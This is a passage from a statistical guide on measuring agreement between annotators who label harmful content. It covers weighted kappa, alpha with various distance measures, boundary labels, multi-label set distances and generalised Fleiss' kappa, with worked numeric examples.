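Jacob Cohen introduced weighted kappa in 1968. Like alpha, it equals 1 − Do / De, where Do is the average distance between the two labels on each item. De is the expected disagreement. To calculate it, we multiply annotator A's rate for each category by annotator B's rate for each category and by the distance between the two categories, then add up the products. If every mismatch has a distance of 1, weighted kappa equals ordinary kappa.

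In a hypothetical example, two teams of two annotators each label 100 items. Every annotator labels 30 items as hate, 30 as harassment and 40 as none. Within each team, disagreements between any two categories are symmetric, so the first annotator chooses hate and the second harassment as often as the reverse.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Both say hate | 20 | 30 |
| Both say harassment | 15 | 20 |
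| Both say none | 35 | 30 |
| Hate against harassment | 20 | 0 |
| Harassment against none | 10 | 20 |
| Kappa, all mismatches equal | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Weighted kappa, hate against harassment counts half | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Weighted kappa, hate against harassment counts nothing | 0.79 | 0.58 |

For Team A with the distance table above, the 20 splits between hate and harassment count half and the 10 splits between harassment and none count in full:

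Do = (20 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.20

Each kind of split can happen in two orders, so the expected figure is

De = 2 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 + 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.57

The terms are for hate against harassment, hate against none, and harassment against none. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.20 / 0.57 = 0.65.

For alpha, De again comes from the pooled labels. Team A's 200 labels are 60 hate, 60 harassment and 80 none. Two labels drawn from these without replacement are 0.573 apart on average, so De is 0.573 and alpha is also 0.65.

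Alpha requires identical labels to have a distance of 0. Cohen did not require this for weighted kappa, and he allowed the distance from hate to none to differ from the distance from none to hate. Distances that depend on direction could make sense when comparing a trainee with an expert, if missing a threat is worse than raising a false alarm. They make little sense when the two annotators are interchangeable, because it is arbitrary which one is called "A".

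Setting the distance between two categories to 0 gives the same coefficient as merging them, so the 0.79 for Team A is what ordinary kappa would be if hate and harassment were a single category. Artstein and Poesio warn that merging categories afterwards isn't equivalent to running the study with fewer categories. Annotators who can choose only "harmful" or "none" may put the boundary between harmful and harmless content in a different place.

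### Why weights can lower the figure

Team B's score drops from 0.70 to 0.65 when confusing hate with harassment counts as half a disagreement. Team B never confused the two, so its observed disagreement stays at 0.20. Annotators labelling by chance would often have confused them, so its expected disagreement falls from 0.66 to 0.57. The score drops because observed disagreement is now a larger share of expected disagreement.

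Reducing the distance between two categories raises the coefficient if that pair's share of the observed disagreement is larger than its share of the expected disagreement, and lowers it if the share is smaller. In this example, the hate and harassment pair makes up 0.18 of the 0.66 expected disagreement, or 27%. It accounts for 67% of Team A's splits and none of Team B's, so reducing its distance raises Team A's coefficient and lowers Team B's.

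The lower figure for Team B is reasonable. The team distinguishes hate from harassment perfectly, and ordinary kappa gives it full credit for that. Someone who cares less about the distinction should give the team less credit for it.

Weighting can have little effect, as Artstein and Poesio's worked example shows. Two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements, requests for information and checks, and they agree on 88. Unweighted kappa is 0.80, and weighted kappa is 0.82 when checks count as halfway between the other two categories. Half of the 12 disagreements involve a check, so the weights reduce observed disagreement by a quarter, but they also reduce expected disagreement by nearly a fifth.

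### Linear and squared distances for severity

When categories form a scale, such as none, mild, serious and severe, the distances between them can be based on their order. With the levels numbered from 1 to k, the linear distance between levels i and j is the number of steps between them divided by the largest possible number, |i − j| / (k − 1), and the squared distance is the square of this value. On a four-level scale, labels one, two and three steps apart have linear distances of 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and squared distances of 0.11, 0.44 and 1.

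The choice of weights can reverse which of two pairs of annotators scores higher on agreement. Suppose each annotator uses each of the four levels 25 times. The first pair differs on 30 items, always by one level. The second pair differs on only 10 items, but in each case one annotator chooses "none" and the other chooses "severe".

| | 30 splits of one step | 10 splits between none and severe |
|---|---|---|
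| All mismatches equal | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Linear distance | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Squared distance | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Squared distances are common because, as Artstein and Poesio explain, alpha began as a comparison of variances. With squared distances, alpha equals 1 minus the ratio of the variance among labels for the same item to the variance among all the labels. This suits measurements like length or temperature, but it isn't a reason to think that confusing "none" with "severe" is exactly nine times as bad as confusing "none" with "mild".

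For harm labels, squared distances are suitable when the main concern is rare, gross errors, such as labeling a credible death threat harmless, while linear distances are suitable when each step of disagreement matters about equally. Both assume that adjacent categories are equally far apart. If a platform leaves mild content up and removes serious content, the step from mild to serious matters more than the step from serious to severe, so the project should use its own distance table.

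### Where the distances should come from

The best basis for setting the distance between two labels is usually what would happen if one replaced the other. If a platform removes hate and harassment in the same way, confusing them changes little for the person who posted, and a small distance is reasonable. If hate leads to a permanent ban and harassment to a warning, the distance should be larger. The same labels may need different distances for different purposes. Someone training a filter may not care which kind of abuse a post contains, while someone counting attacks on religious groups cares a great deal. When strangers will reuse a dataset, the consequences of confusing two labels will vary, so its makers should at least publish the unweighted figure too.

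If a policy arranges its categories in a hierarchy, the distances between labels can be based on that hierarchy. Artstein and Poesio describe a scheme by Geertzen and Bunt in which two labels have a distance below 1 only if one contains the other, and the distance grows with the number of levels between them. This works well for hate and hate/threatening, but it doesn't help with the comment about Haddad. Neither hate nor harassment contains the other, so they would be as far apart as hate and fraud. Artstein and Poesio also note that a hierarchy may not match what annotators find difficult.

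Distances from a hierarchy also depend on how many subcategories the policy defines. One method, which Artstein and Poesio adapt from Melamed and Resnik, spreads a general label evenly over its subcategories and measures how much two labels overlap. If hate has two subcategories, threatening and other, then hate overlaps hate/threatening by a half and the distance is 0.5. If the policy team later splits hate into five subcategories, the overlap falls to a fifth, and the same disagreement between annotators now has a distance of 0.8.

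A project could also ask experts how serious it would be to confuse each pair of categories, then average their answers. Lawyers, moderators and people from targeted groups may know about consequences that the policy's writers didn't consider. Rating every pair is manageable for a short list, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 21 for seven categories to 105 for 15. The experts will also disagree, and an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone said 0.5 or that half said 0 and half said 1. Their individual ratings are worth keeping because they show how much the distances could reasonably vary.

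The worst basis for setting the distance between two categories is how often the annotators confused them. By the rule above, reducing the distance for a pair that annotators confuse more than chance predicts always raises the coefficient. Team B's only confusion is between harassment and none. Halving that distance and leaving the others at 1 would raise its coefficient from 0.70 to 0.81. The project would then be penalizing its annotators less for failing to tell abuse from harmless text because they do it often, even though that is probably the error that matters most.

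However the distances are chosen, the project should write them down before anyone calculates agreement, and preferably before labelling starts. Otherwise it is too easy to try several tables and settle on the one that gives the highest agreement, even without meaning to. If the distances turn out to be clearly wrong, the report can give the results under both the old and new tables.

It should also test other plausible distances. With the distance between hate and harassment set at 0.25, Team A scores 0.71 and Team B 0.62. The teams tie at 0.5, and at 0.75 Team B leads by 0.67 to 0.59. Anyone who wants to call one team more reliable therefore has to justify a distance above or below 0.5. If they can't, they can only say that the teams are good at different things. If the order stayed the same from 0.25 to 0.75, the exact distance wouldn't matter much.

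### Why the usual thresholds don't apply

Artstein and Poesio favour weighted coefficients but warn that they are harder to interpret. Their clearest example is an experiment in which annotators marked the stretch of a conversation that a word like "that" referred to. People mostly agreed on the general area but disagreed about exactly where it began and ended. Alpha was between 0.45 and 0.55 when the distance between two annotations was based on the words they shared. It was 0.998 for the beginnings when distance was based on the boundary's position in the whole conversation, but 0.167 for the beginnings and 0.122 for the ends when distance was based on position relative to the word "that".

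All of these figures describe the same annotations. The 0.998 is high because two random positions in a long conversation are very far apart, which makes a difference of several words look tiny. The 0.122 is low because people nearly always mark something shortly before the word, so guessing a fixed distance back would do almost as well. A severity scale can have the same problem as the 0.998. If a project adds a "catastrophic" level far beyond the rest and some items clearly belong there, the expected disagreement becomes large, and alpha can look excellent while annotators keep disagreeing about mild and serious items.

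A common rule treats 0.8 as good reliability and anything from 0.67 to 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality, though they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose. They don't think the traditional rules apply to weighted coefficients, because a distance table that treats disagreements as minor can raise the coefficient above the threshold for almost any data. Readers therefore need to see the distances to interpret a weighted alpha of, say, 0.82.

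A full table of how often annotators gave each pair of labels to the same item is the most useful thing to publish beside a weighted figure, because readers who disagree with the project's distances can recalculate the figure with their own. With two annotators and three categories, the table has nine cells.

### Boundary labels

A project can let annotators mark an item as borderline instead of choosing distances for confusions between two categories. In the medical benchmark *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians rated each case by how urgently the person needed care. The levels were A (stay at home and watch the symptoms), B (see a doctor in the coming weeks), C (see a doctor in the next day or two) and D (go straight to the emergency department). If two neighbouring levels were both clinically reasonable, the physician could choose a boundary label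 such as "A or B".

The distance between two labels is the smallest squared difference between any level in the first and any level in the second. "A or B" is therefore at distance 0 from both A and B, while A and B are at distance 1 from each other. A and D are at distance 9. Distances above 1 are not a problem, because dividing every distance by 9 would shrink observed and expected disagreement equally and leave alpha unchanged.

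The physicians' ratings of 667 cases had an alpha of 0.545. Linzmayer and colleagues then split the cases by the average distance between pairs of physicians' ratings. The 450 cases with an average of 0.75 or less became the consensus set, with an alpha of 0.863, and the other 217 became the ambiguous set, with an alpha of 0.041. Part of the gap between these two alphas arises because the study used the same distance to sort the cases and to score them, so the figure for the physicians' reliability is the overall alpha of 0.545.

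The cut-off is also more lenient than "consensus" suggests. If three physicians say C and two say D, six of the ten pairs are at distance 1, so the average distance is 0.6 and the case counts as consensus, even though the physicians are split over whether the person should go to hospital immediately. The average can exceed 0.75 only if at least two physicians are two or more levels apart. That may be sensible for a benchmark meant to set aside only serious disagreement, but a harm-labelling project that copied the rule would count many disputes about removing content as consensus.

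Linzmayer and colleagues justify the zero distances by noting that the instructions allow a boundary label when both levels are reasonable, so a physician shouldn't lose points for using one. But a physician who chooses A when "A or B" was available has presumably decided that B isn't equally reasonable. A physician who chooses "A or B" disagrees with that judgment, yet a distance of zero counts the two labels as full agreement.

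Zero distances also let annotators raise the coefficient by being vague. Suppose one annotator labels 50 items harassment and 50 none, and a colleague marks all 100 "harassment or none". Every pair of labels is at distance 0, so observed disagreement is 0. Expected disagreement isn't, because the pooled labels still include the first annotator's 50 harassment and 50 none:

De = 2 × 50 × 50 / (200 × 199) = 0.126

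Alpha is 1 − 0 / 0.126 = 1, a perfect score, even though one person in the pair never made a decision. Weighted kappa can't be calculated, because it uses each annotator's own rates, and its observed and expected disagreement are both 0.

Few annotators use the boundary label on every item, and using it occasionally doesn't always raise alpha. If both annotators used it at random and equally often, observed and expected disagreement would shrink in the same proportion, and alpha would stay about the same. Alpha rises when they use the label on items where they would otherwise have disagreed. The label is partly meant for such items, but alpha rises just as much when annotators use it to avoid a hard decision that the policy does settle.

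A small positive distance reduces the problem. If "harassment or none" were at distance 0.5 from each of its two categories, alpha for the pair above would fall from 1 to −0.33. *AcuityBench* already places "A or B" at 1.5 when combining the physicians' ratings into one label, so a natural alternative is to square that half-step, which gives a distance of 0.25 from both A and B. A project that uses a distance of zero should also calculate alpha with a positive distance and report how often each annotator used a boundary label. If one annotator uses boundary labels on 40% of items and colleagues use them on 5%, the project should discuss the policy with that annotator, regardless of alpha.

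Boundary labels suit categories that exclude each other but have an unclear border, such as hate speech and merely offensive language in HateXplain. They don't suit the comment about Haddad, which plainly belongs in both hate and harassment. Labeling it "hate or harassment" would wrongly record doubt about which category is right.

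## When annotators may tick several categories: distances between sets

If the form lets annotators tick every category that applies, they can mark the comment about Haddad as both hate and harassment. An annotator's label set for an item is all the categories they ticked, and it is empty if they judged the item harmless. Calculating alpha requires a measure of the distance between two label sets. The usual measures can give different distances for the same two sets, and the differences sometimes matter a lot for harm labels.

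### Exact match, Jaccard, MASI and Hamming

Suppose one annotator ticks hate and harassment and another ticks only hate. Exact match, the strictest option, gives these sets a distance of 1, as it does any two sets that differ. It treats every combination of ticks as a separate category. Kirilenko and Stepchenkova (2016), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, point out that four categories produce 16 combinations and ten produce 1,024, and that annotators who partly agree get no credit for it.

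Jaccard distance gives partial credit. It divides the number of categories that both annotators ticked by the number that at least one of them ticked, and subtracts the result from 1:

Jaccard distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The sets {hate, harassment} and {hate} share one category out of two, so their distance is 0.5. The sets {hate, harassment} and {harassment, threat} share one out of three, so their distance is 0.67.

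MASI distance penalizes partial overlap more than Jaccard distance does. *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation* (Passonneau, 2006) gave the measure its name and used it to compare how annotators had marked units of content in summaries. MASI multiplies the Jaccard share by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a category the other lacks, and by 0 if they have nothing in common. The two distances above become 1 − 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.67 and 1 − 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.89.

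This makes some sense for harm labels. An annotator who ticks only hate where a colleague ticks hate and harassment may just have missed a box. If each ticks a category that the other left blank, they more likely read the item differently. But the fractions are a convention, and 0.8 would be as defensible as 2/3.

Hamming distance is the share of categories on which two annotators differ, counting each category as a yes/no question. On a form with four categories, {hate, harassment} and {hate} differ on one, so the distance is 0.25.

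| Label sets | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming, four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {hate, harassment} and {hate} | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| {hate, harassment} and {harassment, threat} | 1 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| {harassment} and {hate} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| {harassment} and empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show a problem for safety teams. In the third row, the annotators agree that the item is harmful but disagree about the kind of harm. In the fourth, one annotator finds the item harmful and the other finds nothing wrong with it. Most platforms would consider the fourth disagreement worse, but Jaccard and MASI give both rows the maximum distance, and Hamming gives the fourth half the distance of the third.

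### The rule for two empty sets

When neither annotator ticks anything, the Jaccard formula divides zero by zero. This happens often in a sample of ordinary traffic, because most items are harmless. The Jaccard function in NLTK, a Python toolkit for language data, has no special case for two empty sets, so a project that uses it has to add one.

Two empty sets should have a distance of 0, because two annotators who both judge a post harmless agree completely and their agreement should count. An empty set should have a distance of 1 from any non-empty set.

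A "none of these" box is an easy way to apply the rule. Two annotators who tick it have identical sets, and someone who ticks it has no category in common with someone who ticks hate, so Jaccard and MASI give the right distances without a special case. The box also distinguishes items an annotator judged harmless from items they skipped. But it adds a question to the Hamming calculation, so a project should leave it out there or say that it was included.

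### Ten items worked through

Take two annotators, A and B, who label ten items for hate (H), harassment (R), threat (V) and sexual content (S).

| Item | A | B | Exact match | Jaccard | MASI | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | empty | empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | H | H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | H, R | H | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 7 | R | H, R | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| 8 | R | H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
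| 9 | R, V | R, V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | R | empty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Observed disagreement, Do | | | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.125 |
| Expected disagreement, De | | | 0.753 | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.278 |
| Alpha, 1 − Do / De | | | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The expected disagreement, De, is calculated by pooling all 20 label sets: nine are empty, four are {H}, three are {R}, two are {H, R} and two are {R, V}. They form 190 pairs. In 36 pairs both sets are empty, so the distance is 0. In 99 pairs only one set is empty, so the distance is 1. In the other 55 pairs neither set is empty, and the Jaccard distances add up to 32.67. De is therefore (99 + 32.67) / 190 = 0.693, and alpha is 1 − 0.300 / 0.693 = 0.57. The other three columns use the same pairs with different distances.

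Exact match suits cases where the complete label set must be right, for example because each combination goes to a different team of reviewers. The annotators got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement on this measure. Jaccard and MASI measure how much their ticks overlap, and MASI gives less credit for the partial overlaps on items 6 and 7. Hamming measures how consistently they answered the separate yes/no questions.

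None of these figures measures whether A and B would flag the same items, which is often what matters for a filter. To measure that, we can reduce each set to harmful or not harmful. The annotators then differ only on item 10, so Do is 0.1. De is 99 / 190 = 0.521, and alpha is 0.81. Alpha for the same twenty label sets ranges from 0.47 to 0.81, depending on how the sets are compared. A project that reported only 0.81 would hide a lot of disagreement about the kind of harm.

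Calculating alpha for each category shows where that confusion is:

| Category | Ticks, out of 20 | Items on which A and B differ | Do | De | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 6 | 7, 8 | 0.2 | 6 × 14 / 190 = 0.442 | 0.55 |
| Harassment | 7 | 6, 8, 10 | 0.3 | 7 × 13 / 190 = 0.479 | 0.37 |
| Threat | 2 | none | 0 | 2 × 18 / 190 = 0.189 | 1 |
| Sexual | 0 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Agreement is weakest on harassment. A ticked harassment on five items and hate on two, while B ticked harassment on two and hate on four, so they seem to differ in which of the two categories they tend to use. The perfect score for threats depends on item 9 alone. If B had missed that threat, Do and De would both be 0.1 and alpha would fall from 1 to 0. Sexual content has no coefficient because nobody ticked it, so the expected disagreement is zero. Reporting alpha as 1 would be wrong, since the sample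 contains no evidence about whether these annotators can recognise sexual content.

The rule for empty sets makes a larger difference here than the choice between Jaccard and MASI. If a project deleted the four items that both annotators left empty, Jaccard alpha would fall from 0.57 to 0.24. If its software treated every blank form as missing data, item 10 would also drop out, because it would have only one label set left, and alpha would be 0.33. The second mistake deletes the one case in which the annotators disagreed about whether an item was harmful. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, warn against the reverse error of recording a missing answer as a "no".

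Some projects report several figures. *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset in which annotators accept or reject possible car features and may reject all of them, reports the rate of exact matches, a kappa for the separate yes/no decisions, and alpha with MASI distance. It also reports the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared categories divided by the total number of ticks by both annotators. For {hate, harassment} and {hate}, the Dice score is 2/3, which is higher than Jaccard's 1/2.

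A paper may also report average MASI similarity without using it in alpha, but this average is hard to interpret. In simulations by Menzner and Leidner, annotators who ticked each category at random 80% of the time had an average MASI similarity of 0.79. Annotators who copied the correct answers with a 10% error rate averaged only 0.69 when the true rate of each category was 20%. The random annotators scored higher because they ticked so many categories that their sets were bound to overlap. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), in which annotators could assign several emotions to a recording, avoids this problem by using MASI as the distance in alpha.

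### Why the pooled figure is a weighted average

The Hamming alpha of 0.55 lies between the figures for harassment and threats. It always will, because Menzner and Leidner prove that a Hamming-based coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for the separate categories. A rare harm can get so little weight that it barely affects the result.

For category j, let p be the share of all decisions in which annotators ticked it. Let D be the share of items on which two annotators differ about it. If they ticked at random at the pooled rate, one would tick and the other wouldn't with probability

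E = 2p(1 − p)

The coefficient for that category alone is K = 1 − D / E, so E − D = E × K.

Hamming distance averages the differences over all the categories. Observed disagreement is therefore the sum of the Ds divided by the number of categories, and expected disagreement is the sum of the Es divided by the same number, which cancels. The pooled coefficient is

1 − ΣD / ΣE = Σ(E − D) / ΣE = Σ(E × K) / ΣE

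This is the average of the Ks, with each category weighted by its E. A category that nobody ticked has an E of 0, so it doesn't affect the average.

| Category | p | D | Weight, E | Coefficient, K | E × K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.420 | 0.52 | 0.220 |
| Harassment | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.455 | 0.34 | 0.155 |
| Threat | 0.10 | 0 | 0.180 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Sexual | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
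| Sum | | | 1.055 | | 0.555 |

The pooled coefficient is 0.555 / 1.055 = 0.53. Calculating it directly gives the same answer. Observed disagreement is 0.125 and expected disagreement is 1.055 / 4 = 0.264, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.125 / 0.264 = 0.53.

Alpha was 0.55 because its expected disagreement excludes pairs of a label set with itself. With M label sets, this multiplies expected disagreement by M / (M − 1), here 20/19. The factor is the same for every category, so alpha is also a weighted average of the category alphas. Weighting 0.55 for hate, 0.37 for harassment and 1 for threats by 84, 91 and 36 gives 0.55.

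A category's weight is largest when annotators tick it half the time, and it shrinks quickly as the category becomes rare. At a rate of 1%, the weight is 0.0198, about a twenty-fifth of the maximum. Suppose a project labels only hate and threats. Annotators tick hate 30% of the time, with a coefficient of 0.8, and threats 1% of the time. If they agreed on threats no better than chance, the pooled coefficient would still be 0.76. The pooled coefficient can therefore be respectable even when annotators fail completely on the most important category.

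Adding categories that no annotator uses raises raw Hamming agreement but does not change the pooled coefficient. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators label four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias and never use 20 of them. Deleting those 20 lowers raw agreement from 0.91 to 0.76 but leaves the pooled coefficient at 0.23. With some other chance baselines, unused categories do affect the coefficient.

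Hamming distance also does not show which differences occur together. On item 8, A ticked harassment and B ticked hate, which looks like one confusion between two neighbouring categories. Two unrelated omissions on two separate items would add the same amount to observed disagreement. To tell these cases apart, a project needs to count how often one annotator ticked only hate where the other ticked only harassment.

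### Generalised Fleiss' kappa

Moons and Vandervieren reached the same coefficient by another route. They wanted to measure agreement among teachers who mark mathematics exams by ticking every comment that applies to a student's answer. For each category c, they calculate the share of annotator pairs that agree, whether by both ticking it or by both leaving it blank (Po), and the share expected by chance from the pooled rate (Pe). They then add up over the categories before dividing:

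kappa = Σ(Po − Pe) / Σ(1 − Pe)

On the ten items this gives 0.53, the same as the pooled coefficient above, because 1 − Pe is the weight E. If every annotator ticks exactly one category per item, the formula reduces to ordinary Fleiss' kappa, which is why they call it a generalisation. Adding up before dividing also avoids a problem with averaging the separate kappas, where the average is undefined if even one category is unused, as sexual content is here.

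A project can give each category a weight, w, that reflects its importance:

kappa = Σw(Po − Pe) / Σw(1 − Pe)

If threats count five times as much as the other categories, the coefficient for the ten items rises from 0.53 to 0.72, entirely because of the one threat that both annotators ticked. These weights multiply the ones that come from prevalence, so a weight of five doesn't give threats five times the influence of hate. Setting w to 1 / (1 − Pe) gives every category equal influence and turns the coefficient into a plain average over the categories that annotators used (0.62 here). This average is easy to explain, but it gives a category with one positive item as much influence as a category with hundreds.

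The coefficient can also handle nested categories such as hate and hate/threatening. If annotators can tick hate/threatening only after ticking hate, someone who didn't tick hate never had to decide on hate/threatening. Counting their blank as a "no" would penalise the pair twice for one disagreement. Moons and Vandervieren therefore compare annotators on a subcategory only if both had the chance to tick it. They also multiply the subcategory's contribution by the share of all decisions in which it was available. If two annotators label 100 items and tick hate 40 times between them, hate/threatening was available in 40 of 200 decisions, so the multiplier is 0.2.

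In their exam example, three teachers marked six students' answers, and one comment was available in only ten of 18 decisions. Agreement on that comment was worse than chance, at −0.24, but it made up only about 6% of the total weight, and the overall kappa was 0.69. For harm labels, the drawback is the same as with violent hate on Twitter, because the comparison leaves out items on which annotators disagree about whether the content is hateful at all.

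Moons and Vandervieren state the assumption behind this, that two annotators who both leave a category blank agree just as much as two who both tick it. In the ten-item example there are 40 pairs of yes/no answers. The annotators differ in five pairs, both tick the category in five and both leave it blank in 30, so six-sevenths of their raw agreement comes from shared blanks.

Whether those 30 blanks are judgements depends on how people fill in the form. Marchal, Scholman and colleagues (2022), in *Establishing Annotation Quality in Multi-Label Annotations*, object that annotators with a list of 40 or more categories probably consider only the few that seem relevant. That is likely true of a long dropdown menu. But if the form asks "Does this contain a threat?" and requires an answer, a "no" is as much a judgement as a "yes". The "no" can be more valuable, for instance when the labels will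 train a filter that mustn't block harmless posts.

Because kappa treats ticks and blanks symmetrically, a category that everyone ticks on every item contributes nothing, just like a category that no one uses. In one of the paper's examples, four raters agree completely on two categories that apply to all ten subjects and split two against two on a third, and kappa is −0.33. Moons and Vandervieren suggest setting chance agreement to 0 for the two perfect categories, which raises kappa to 0.73. In a red-teaming project that collects only successful attacks, this correction would raise kappa when annotators tick "harmful" every time, which they could do without reading anything. It is better to leave kappa uncorrected and say that the sample can't be used to test that category.

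### Overlap, divided votes and simulated chance

Several other coefficients score partial agreement differently. Moons and Vandervieren describe one called proportional overlap, which Mezzich and colleagues proposed in 1981 for psychiatrists who give a patient more than one diagnosis. Agreement on an item is the number of categories both people chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose, and chance agreement is the average of this figure over all pairs of label sets in the data. With complete data and the rule for empty sets, proportional overlap equals alpha with Jaccard distance, so the ten items again give 0.57.

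Without that rule, the proportional overlap between two empty sets is undefined, so those pairs are left out and the figure becomes 0.42. Moons and Vandervieren had this problem in their exam data, where two teachers had ticked nothing for one student and the method couldn't count this as agreement.

They also compared the methods on Mezzich's data, in which 30 child psychiatrists diagnosed 27 cases using 20 categories. Proportional overlap gave 0.27 and generalised Fleiss' kappa gave 0.375. The gap comes from how the two methods score partly matching diagnoses and categories that two psychiatrists both left blank. Empty sets can't explain it, because "no diagnosis" was itself a category and every psychiatrist chose at least one.

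Fuzzy kappa, from Kirilenko and Stepchenkova, lets annotators say how strongly an item belongs to each category. An annotator who ticks hate and harassment equally gives each a weight of 0.5, and one who ticks only hate gives it 1. Agreement on an item is the smaller of the two annotators' weights for each category, added up over all categories. For {hate, harassment} and {hate} this is 0.5. If annotators rank their categories, the first can get a larger weight than the second, which would suit a platform that needs to know the main harm in a post.

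In their example, two people coded 100 tourism photographs of Peru, giving each photograph up to four of 20 categories. Fuzzy kappa was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.87) with equal weights and 0.80 with weights that fell from the first category to the last. Using only the first category gave an ordinary kappa of 0.76 (0.67 to 0.85). They suggest that people describe such photographs more consistently when they can choose several categories, but the evidence for this is weak because the intervals overlap. The 0.76 is also only an estimate of agreement under forced choice, since the coders knew they could add more categories.

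Augmented kappa looks similar but treats a primary and a secondary label as one choice divided in two. Rosenberg and Binkowski (2004), in *Augmenting the kappa statistic to determine interannotator reliability for multiply labeled data*, multiply the two annotators' weights for each category instead of taking the smaller one. If both annotators tick hate and harassment with equal weight, their agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though their label sets are identical.

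This is the agreement they would reach if each picked one of their two labels at random, so augmented kappa brings back the problem that ticking several boxes was meant to solve. In simulations by Menzner and Leidner, annotators who agreed perfectly had an augmented kappa between 0.04 and 0.38, depending on how many categories they ticked. The measure is reasonable if an item can have only one correct category and a second tick means the annotator is unsure, but it is wrong for the Haddad comment.

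It is useful as a diagnostic, however. Rosenberg and Binkowski had 380 emails labelled with ten types, such as question, answer and scheduling, and calculated kappa with different weights on the secondary label. Average kappa barely changed, from 0.30 when they ignored secondary labels to 0.28 when they weighted both labels equally. But 47 emails showed more agreement with equal weights, mostly because the annotators had chosen the same two labels in opposite orders. Often these emails contained both a question and an answer to a different question. The same comparison could help a harm-labelling project find items that belong in two categories.

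Marchal and colleagues address a different weakness. If annotators count as agreeing whenever they share at least one label, they can raise their agreement by ticking more boxes. With five equally common categories, two people who each pick one at random match 20% of the time, while two people who each pick two share at least one 70% of the time. Ordinary kappa formulas don't account for this, so Marchal and colleagues simulate annotators who tick as many labels as the real ones did, drawn at random from each annotator's own category rates. They use the average agreement over many simulations as the agreement expected by chance.

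One test used 884 sentences that two experts had labelled for how each continued the text before it. The first expert gave two labels to 11.4% of the items and the second to 65.5%. When sharing one label was enough, agreement was 0.79 and the coefficient was 0.68. When extra labels counted against the annotators, using a score equivalent to Dice, the coefficient was 0.50. The experts usually agreed on one label but not on whether to add another. The 0.68 figure is relevant for a project that will keep only one label per item, but seldom for harm labelling, because {hate, threat} and {hate} would count as full agreement although one annotator had missed a threat.

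The simulation also needs a small change for harm labels because it draws labels one at a time. With a "none of these" box, this would produce impossible sets such as {none, hate}. Drawing whole sets from those each annotator chose avoids this and preserves the tendency of some categories to occur together. The last row of the next table uses whole-set draws.

| Measure | Agreement on {H, R} and {H} | On {H, R} and {R, V} | On {H, R} and {H, R} | Coefficient for the ten items |
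|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Fleiss' kappa | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.53 |
| Proportional overlap | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Fuzzy kappa, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.57 |
| Augmented kappa, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| At least one shared label, whole sets redrawn | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 |

In the fuzzy and augmented figures, "none of these" counts as a label, because an empty set would otherwise have no weight to compare. *The Reliability of Multi-Valued Coding of Data* (Krippendorff and Craggs, 2016) offers another option, a version of alpha designed for items with several values.

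### Choosing a measure

The choice depends first on whether leaving a category unticked counts as a judgement. If annotators had to answer yes or no for every category, generalised Fleiss' kappa or Hamming alpha is suitable, and the project should also publish the separate category figures, since the pooled figure averages them. If annotators picked from a long list, alpha with Jaccard or MASI distance is safer. MASI is better when the project wants to penalise contradictory sets more heavily than sets that differ only because one annotator left something out. The difference between Jaccard and MASI is usually small (0.57 against 0.53 in the example), so the choice between them matters little.

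Before calculating distances with nested categories, the project needs to add the parent category wherever an annotator ticked a subcategory. Otherwise, if one annotator ticks only hate/threatening and another ticks only hate, their Jaccard distance is 1, as if they had nothing in common. Adding the parent makes the sets {hate, hate/threatening} and {hate}, and the distance falls to 0.5. The project can then keep using Jaccard or MASI, or use the version of generalised Fleiss' kappa for hierarchies. Menzner and Leidner advise against plain Hamming distance for nested categories because it treats every answer as independent of the others.

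When missing a category could do serious harm, as with credible threats or the sexual abuse of children, a coefficient for whole label sets is not enough. Giving that category more weight helps only partly, because the coefficient still combines agreement on it with agreement on the other categories. The project should report agreement on that category separately, along with the number of items on which at least one annotator ticked it, so that readers can see when a perfect score is based on a single item.

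If missing harm altogether is the most serious error, a project can give it more weight in the distance. For example, it could keep a distance of 1 between an empty set and any non-empty set and halve the Jaccard distance between two non-empty sets. Confusing harassment with hate would then count half as much as overlooking harassment on an otherwise harmless post. Alpha for the ten items would be 0.67, compared with 0.57 for plain Jaccard. As with any table of distances, the project has to choose the factor of one half before it sees the labels.

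## Rare harms: how the chance baseline changes the result

When a harm is rare, two annotators agree on almost every item just by leaving the category blank. Suppose they check 1,000 items for threats, and each marks 10, with 5 in common. They agree on 990 items, so raw agreement is 0.99, yet each rejected half of the threats the other found. Depending on the coefficient, a project could report this result as 0.49 or 0.99.

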